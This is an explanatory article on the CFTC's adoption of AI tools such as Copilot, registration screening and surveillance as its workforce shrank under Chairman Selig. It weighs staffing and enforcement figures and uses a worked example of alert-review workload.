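On 5 December 2024, seven months after AI Day, CFTC staff issued an advisory on firms' use of AI. In *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*, Behnam (2024) discussed the agency's own use of AI and wrote of an "internal transformation". Under its first agency-wide AI strategy, the CFTC would train staff and use data to get more out of limited resources in risk monitoring, surveillance, examinations and enforcement. It would look for the projects with the highest return.

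Behnam was thinking of a workforce of about 700. Michael Selig, who became chairman in December 2025, took over a workforce more than a fifth smaller. He has gone further than Behnam, claiming that AI and automation can make up for the people who left.

### What is in use and what is planned

In 2024 the CFTC was testing standard generative AI tools in small pilots. In September of that year, Kaouk wrote that the agency controlled where the models ran so that no data left its networks, and that it was drafting a list of the AI tools staff could use and the tasks they could use them for.

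Under Selig, the CFTC expanded its use of AI beyond pilots. On 16 April 2026 he told the House Agriculture Committee that the agency was training all its staff on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into ordinary office software, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Chairman Says AI Helps Agency Run More Like a Business*. The rollout was still at an early stage. FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims* quotes him as saying that Microsoft's products "will allow our staff to start incorporating AI into their workflows".

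A second tool is for registration. A company that wants to run a futures exchange has to apply to the CFTC. Selig told CoinDesk in late April that the agency was building AI tools to flag blank spaces, inadequate descriptions and other obvious faults in applications, PYMNTS reported. This seems a sensible place to start, because a missing answer is easy to verify, and an employee loses only a few minutes if the tool wrongly flags a complete one. Staff also have many applications to review. According to *The facts speak* (2026), an article from FIA, the derivatives industry's trade association, the CFTC oversaw between 12 and 18 exchanges for nearly three decades, then 23 in fiscal 2025, with 13 more applications pending.

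Market surveillance is harder, and Selig has been less specific about it. In the same interview he said the CFTC already had some tools that could help staff draw conclusions about certain trades and was building others. Six months later the agency was still building AI tools for this work, judging by the Law360 headline *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

The CFTC publishes an inventory of its AI uses. The recently updated list had just three entries in April 2026, according to FedScoop, which did not name them. The list may understate the total because federal rules let agencies omit some uses, which Kaouk planned to track internally. Even so, the short list suggests that most of Selig's programme was still to come when he told Congress about it.

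Some of the agency's automated monitoring doesn't depend on the new programme. According to the CFTC's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026), staff combined the positions of thousands of accounts across futures, options and swaps, and estimated at least weekly how much the major accounts would lose in extreme markets. The year before, they had done this "regularly" and, by the report's description, with fewer kinds of position. So at least one data-heavy task grew while the workforce shrank, though the report does not describe it as AI.

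### How far staffing and enforcement fell

In the CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), Inspector General Christopher Skinner counted about 708 full-time equivalents on the payroll at the end of September 2024 and 556 a year later, a 21.5% drop. Part of the drop occurred while Goldsmith Romero was still a commissioner.

Press reports put the cut at between a fifth and a quarter, mainly because their counts end on different dates. Representative Angie Craig, the senior Democrat on the House Agriculture Committee, put the staff at 543 in April 2026, 23% below Skinner's figure of 708 in September 2024. *CFTC Staffing Falls 24% as Insider Risks Rise*, from the crypto news site Blockport, gives 535 for February and measures the fall from President Trump's return to office. NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026)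 reports a 22% drop between January 2024 and January 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Skinner's figure, and NPR's dates may be off by a year.

Selig is also hiring. He asked Congress for $410 million for fiscal 2027, up 12%, and for 650 full-time equivalents, 14 more than the year before, according to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026). The requested staffing level is over 100 more than the number Craig gave for April. In October a CFTC spokesman told NPR that the agency was on track to hire roughly 100 people by the end of 2026.

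Few of the new posts seem to be in enforcement. The request would pay for 108 enforcement staff, compared with 140 filled positions in 2025, according to Blockport.

Enforcement fell much further than staffing. The CFTC brought nearly 80% fewer actions in 2025 than its annual average over the previous decade, NPR calculated from the agency's reports. But the agency's leaders had also changed its enforcement priorities. Under Caroline Pham, the acting chairman for most of 2025, the enforcement division closed about half of its open matters and merged nine specialized task forces into two, according to Paul Weiss. The CFTC has since promised to give less attention to "technical infractions" and to concentrate on fraud, manipulation and theft of customers' money.

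So we can't tell from the 80% what losing a fifth of the staff did. Former enforcement lawyers blame both causes. Joe Konizeski, whom the agency forced out in 2025 after 26 years, told NPR that Pham had ordered staff to close their crypto cases. He said the CFTC then dropped others because it was short of people, including a foreign exchange fraud case. He has reason to be angry with the agency, but if he is right about that case, a better surveillance tool would not have helped, because the CFTC had already found the suspected fraud and lacked the people to pursue it.

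Examinations are a less visible measure, and perhaps a fairer one. To check an exchange's cybersecurity, staff review its data, interview its managers and technical experts, and write a report. The CFTC finished six of these examinations at trading platforms and data repositories in fiscal 2024 and three in fiscal 2025, although the breakdown for 2025 adds up to four. It finished five at clearinghouses in each year. Over the same period, completed reviews of new trading platforms rose from two to six. Numbers this small vary from year to year, but they would be consistent with an agency spending more of its remaining staff time on admitting new firms.

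### Whether AI can make up the difference

At the April hearing, Craig asked Selig whether the CFTC could be effective with so many fewer people. Selig replied that it was running "more efficiently and effectively than ever before" and pointed to AI, automation and new surveillance systems (Rev transcript, *CFTC House Hearing*).

Part of his case rests on the exchanges rather than on AI. He told Craig that they are the "first line of defense" and the CFTC is the second. Exchanges watch their own markets and certify that new contracts are not easy to manipulate, and the agency checks their work. CFTC rules require each futures exchange to have an automated surveillance system, as Johnson (2025) noted in *Keynote Remarks Of CFTC Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson At RegHub Summit London*. A regulator that mostly supervises the exchanges' surveillance can be much smaller than one that does all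 the surveillance itself.

Craig answered that the workforce is "stretched too thin". She asked for "the tools, staff, and capacity" to respond quickly, so she was not arguing against technology. She worried that digital assets and prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events such as elections, had added to the agency's older duties. FIA found that the number of listed contracts had risen 167% since 2024. Exchanges certify most new contracts themselves, but CFTC staff still have to check them against the law and watch the trading.

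Representative Andrea Salinas also said that understaffing had left regulators unable to keep pace (Office of Rep. Andrea Salinas, *Rep. Andrea Salinas Questions CFTC Chairman*, 2026). In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to review the CFTC's staffing cuts (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Calls For GAO Investigation Into Deep CFTC Staffing Cuts*, 2026). The GAO planned to begin its review in December 2026.

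The two sides are a bit closer than they sound. When Selig told the committee that the CFTC would be "adequately staffed", he was talking about the 650 positions in his budget, which would put staffing 8% below the 2024 level. The 543 people then at work were 23% below it. He would hardly need to hire 100 people if AI already made up the whole difference. His budget suggests, more modestly than some of his remarks, that the agency needs most of its old workforce back and can use AI to cover the rest and some of the growth.

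That could well be true, but Selig has offered little evidence for it, and press accounts of the hearing include no estimate of the hours that Copilot or the registration tool would save. FIA's article supports his budget, and its author oversaw the CFTC in 2007, when it had only 437 people. Even so, the author writes that automated surveillance "still takes human oversight to analyze the data and make judgments".

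### The time it takes to review alerts

As the spoofing example showed, most of a surveillance model's flags can be wrong. A second invented example shows how much staff time it can take to review them. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 trading patterns in a week, of which 20 are manipulative. It catches 90% of those, or 18, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,980, or about 100. Analysts then have about 118 alerts to review, of which only 18 are right. If each takes four hours, the week's alerts take about 470 hours, which is full-time work for about 12 people.

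If the staff falls from 12 analysts to nine, they have 360 hours, enough to review 90 alerts. If they review alerts in no particular order, they will reach about 14 of the 18 real cases. Two other manipulators never triggered an alert, so about six of the 20 go undetected. The analysts could review every alert by spending three hours on each, but they would probably make more mistakes.

A better tool changes the result, though it matters a great deal in which way it is better:

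| Tool and market | Alerts | Correct alerts | Hours to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 118 | 18 | 471 |
| Catches all 20 manipulators | 120 | 20 | 479 |
| Wrongly flags 0.5% instead of 1% | 68 | 18 | 272 |
| Wrongly flags 0.5%, in a market twice the size | 136 | 36 | 543 |

Halving the false alarms would save nearly 200 hours, while catching every manipulator, though worth doing, would save no time. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.7% would be enough for nine analysts to do the work of 12. The tool could also rank the alerts so that analysts start with the most suspicious. On these numbers, Selig's claim is plausible for reviewing alerts.

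The last row, in which the market doubles, is closer to Craig's concern. Even the improved tool then produces more work than the original 12 analysts could handle. The 18 correct alerts are also only leads. After the review, the agency may have to demand records, question traders and persuade a court that they meant to manipulate the market for each one. A tool that finds more manipulation creates more of this work for a smaller enforcement division.

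The agency also needs someone to measure the false alarms, but the CFTC Office of Inspector General reported that the chief risk officer had left in March 2023 and that one employee was overseeing risk management for the whole agency. It did call the agency's cybersecurity effective. In June 2026 the CFTC appointed Donald Battle as chief data innovation officer (Mamudi, 2026, *CFTC announces senior staff appointments*).

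### Johnson on regulators' own tools

Kristin Johnson spoke about supervisory technology far more directly than Goldsmith Romero did, and covered both its benefits and its limits. In a July 2025 speech, Johnson cited a survey of 50 supervisory authorities, 47 of which had supervisory technology projects under way. Authorities with a comprehensive strategy were much more likely to have put important tools into use.

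She also said that machine learning, which banks use to look for money laundering, had "dramatically reduced" the number of false alerts their compliance teams receive. The CFTC has fewer confirmed cases than banks for a model to learn from, but the example supports Selig's hopes.

Johnson's reservations were about reliability. At the London summit that June, she said that firms and regulators alike need "appropriate assurances that the tools will operate safely and reliably", especially in surveillance and compliance. She wanted controls on a model's input data, and testing and monitoring of its output. She warned that models can hallucinate, or state false things as fact. In July she added that firms were right to hold back from generative AI where they must be able to explain a result.

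That last remark was about firms, but it applies at least as strongly to an enforcement lawyer. Copilot is generative AI. Someone will probably notice if it summarizes a meeting badly, but if it misstates a trader's messages in an investigation, the error may harm the trader. Selig told the April hearing that AI would be "very helpful in surveilling and bringing the investigations", according to Coin Insider's *AI Helps CFTC Manage Crypto, Prediction Market Growth*. When Representative April McClain Delaney asked whether the CFTC was using AI with appropriate human oversight, the answer FedScoop reported was mostly about productivity.

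Johnson thought regulators should invest in data systems and recruit "AI-savvy talent" to use supervisory technology well. Selig has presented the technology mainly as a way to manage with fewer people.

### Goldsmith Romero's position and the one-member commission

Goldsmith Romero's reasoning began with firms' use of AI rather than the agency's workload. In her farewell appearance at the Brookings Institution, she said that AI in finance was about to "explode", largely for the good, and repeated her view that regulators must keep pace. She described learning how firms use AI as "a continuing conversation". On this view, the CFTC has to know more as firms use more AI.

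She and Selig could both be right, because she was talking about understanding firms' AI and he was talking about using the agency's own. If Copilot saves an examiner a day a week on paperwork, the examiner could spend that day testing a clearinghouse's margin model. But the examiner would have to know how, and training in Copilot does not teach that. The CFTC's spokesman said only that the 100 new employees would work in "mission critical areas", so it is unclear how many will have such skills.

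She spoke at Brookings about seven months before Selig took office. She was giving her general position on expertise, not judging his tools or cuts that were still under way. She said she was going to teach at Georgetown's law school and would keep sharing her views.

Klein noted that departures would soon leave the CFTC with one member. Goldsmith Romero said there had been five commissioners for almost her whole term, and that she and her colleagues had changed one another's minds. She thought rules made that way last longer, because the other party has less reason to reverse them when it returns to power. She said it would be "really, really hard" for a single commissioner to write rules for crypto. She also thought coordination with other regulators depends on full commissions, since "you can't have one person doing everything". When a reporter asked whether one commissioner could legally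 issue rules, she declined to give a legal opinion.

Her warning was about rules and applies less directly to software. Since the chairman runs the agency, a full commission would not have needed to vote on Copilot. But other commissioners could have asked in public how often a surveillance tool was wrong, and Johnson probably would have. With one commissioner, those questions are left to Congress, the inspector general and the press.

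At the April hearing, Craig asked Selig to promise not to finalize any new rules while he was the only commissioner. Selig refused, saying the agency could not slow its work on protections for investors and customers, according to Rev. The House Agriculture Committee (2026) wrote to President Trump about the commission's membership on 15 May, when four of the five seats were still empty.
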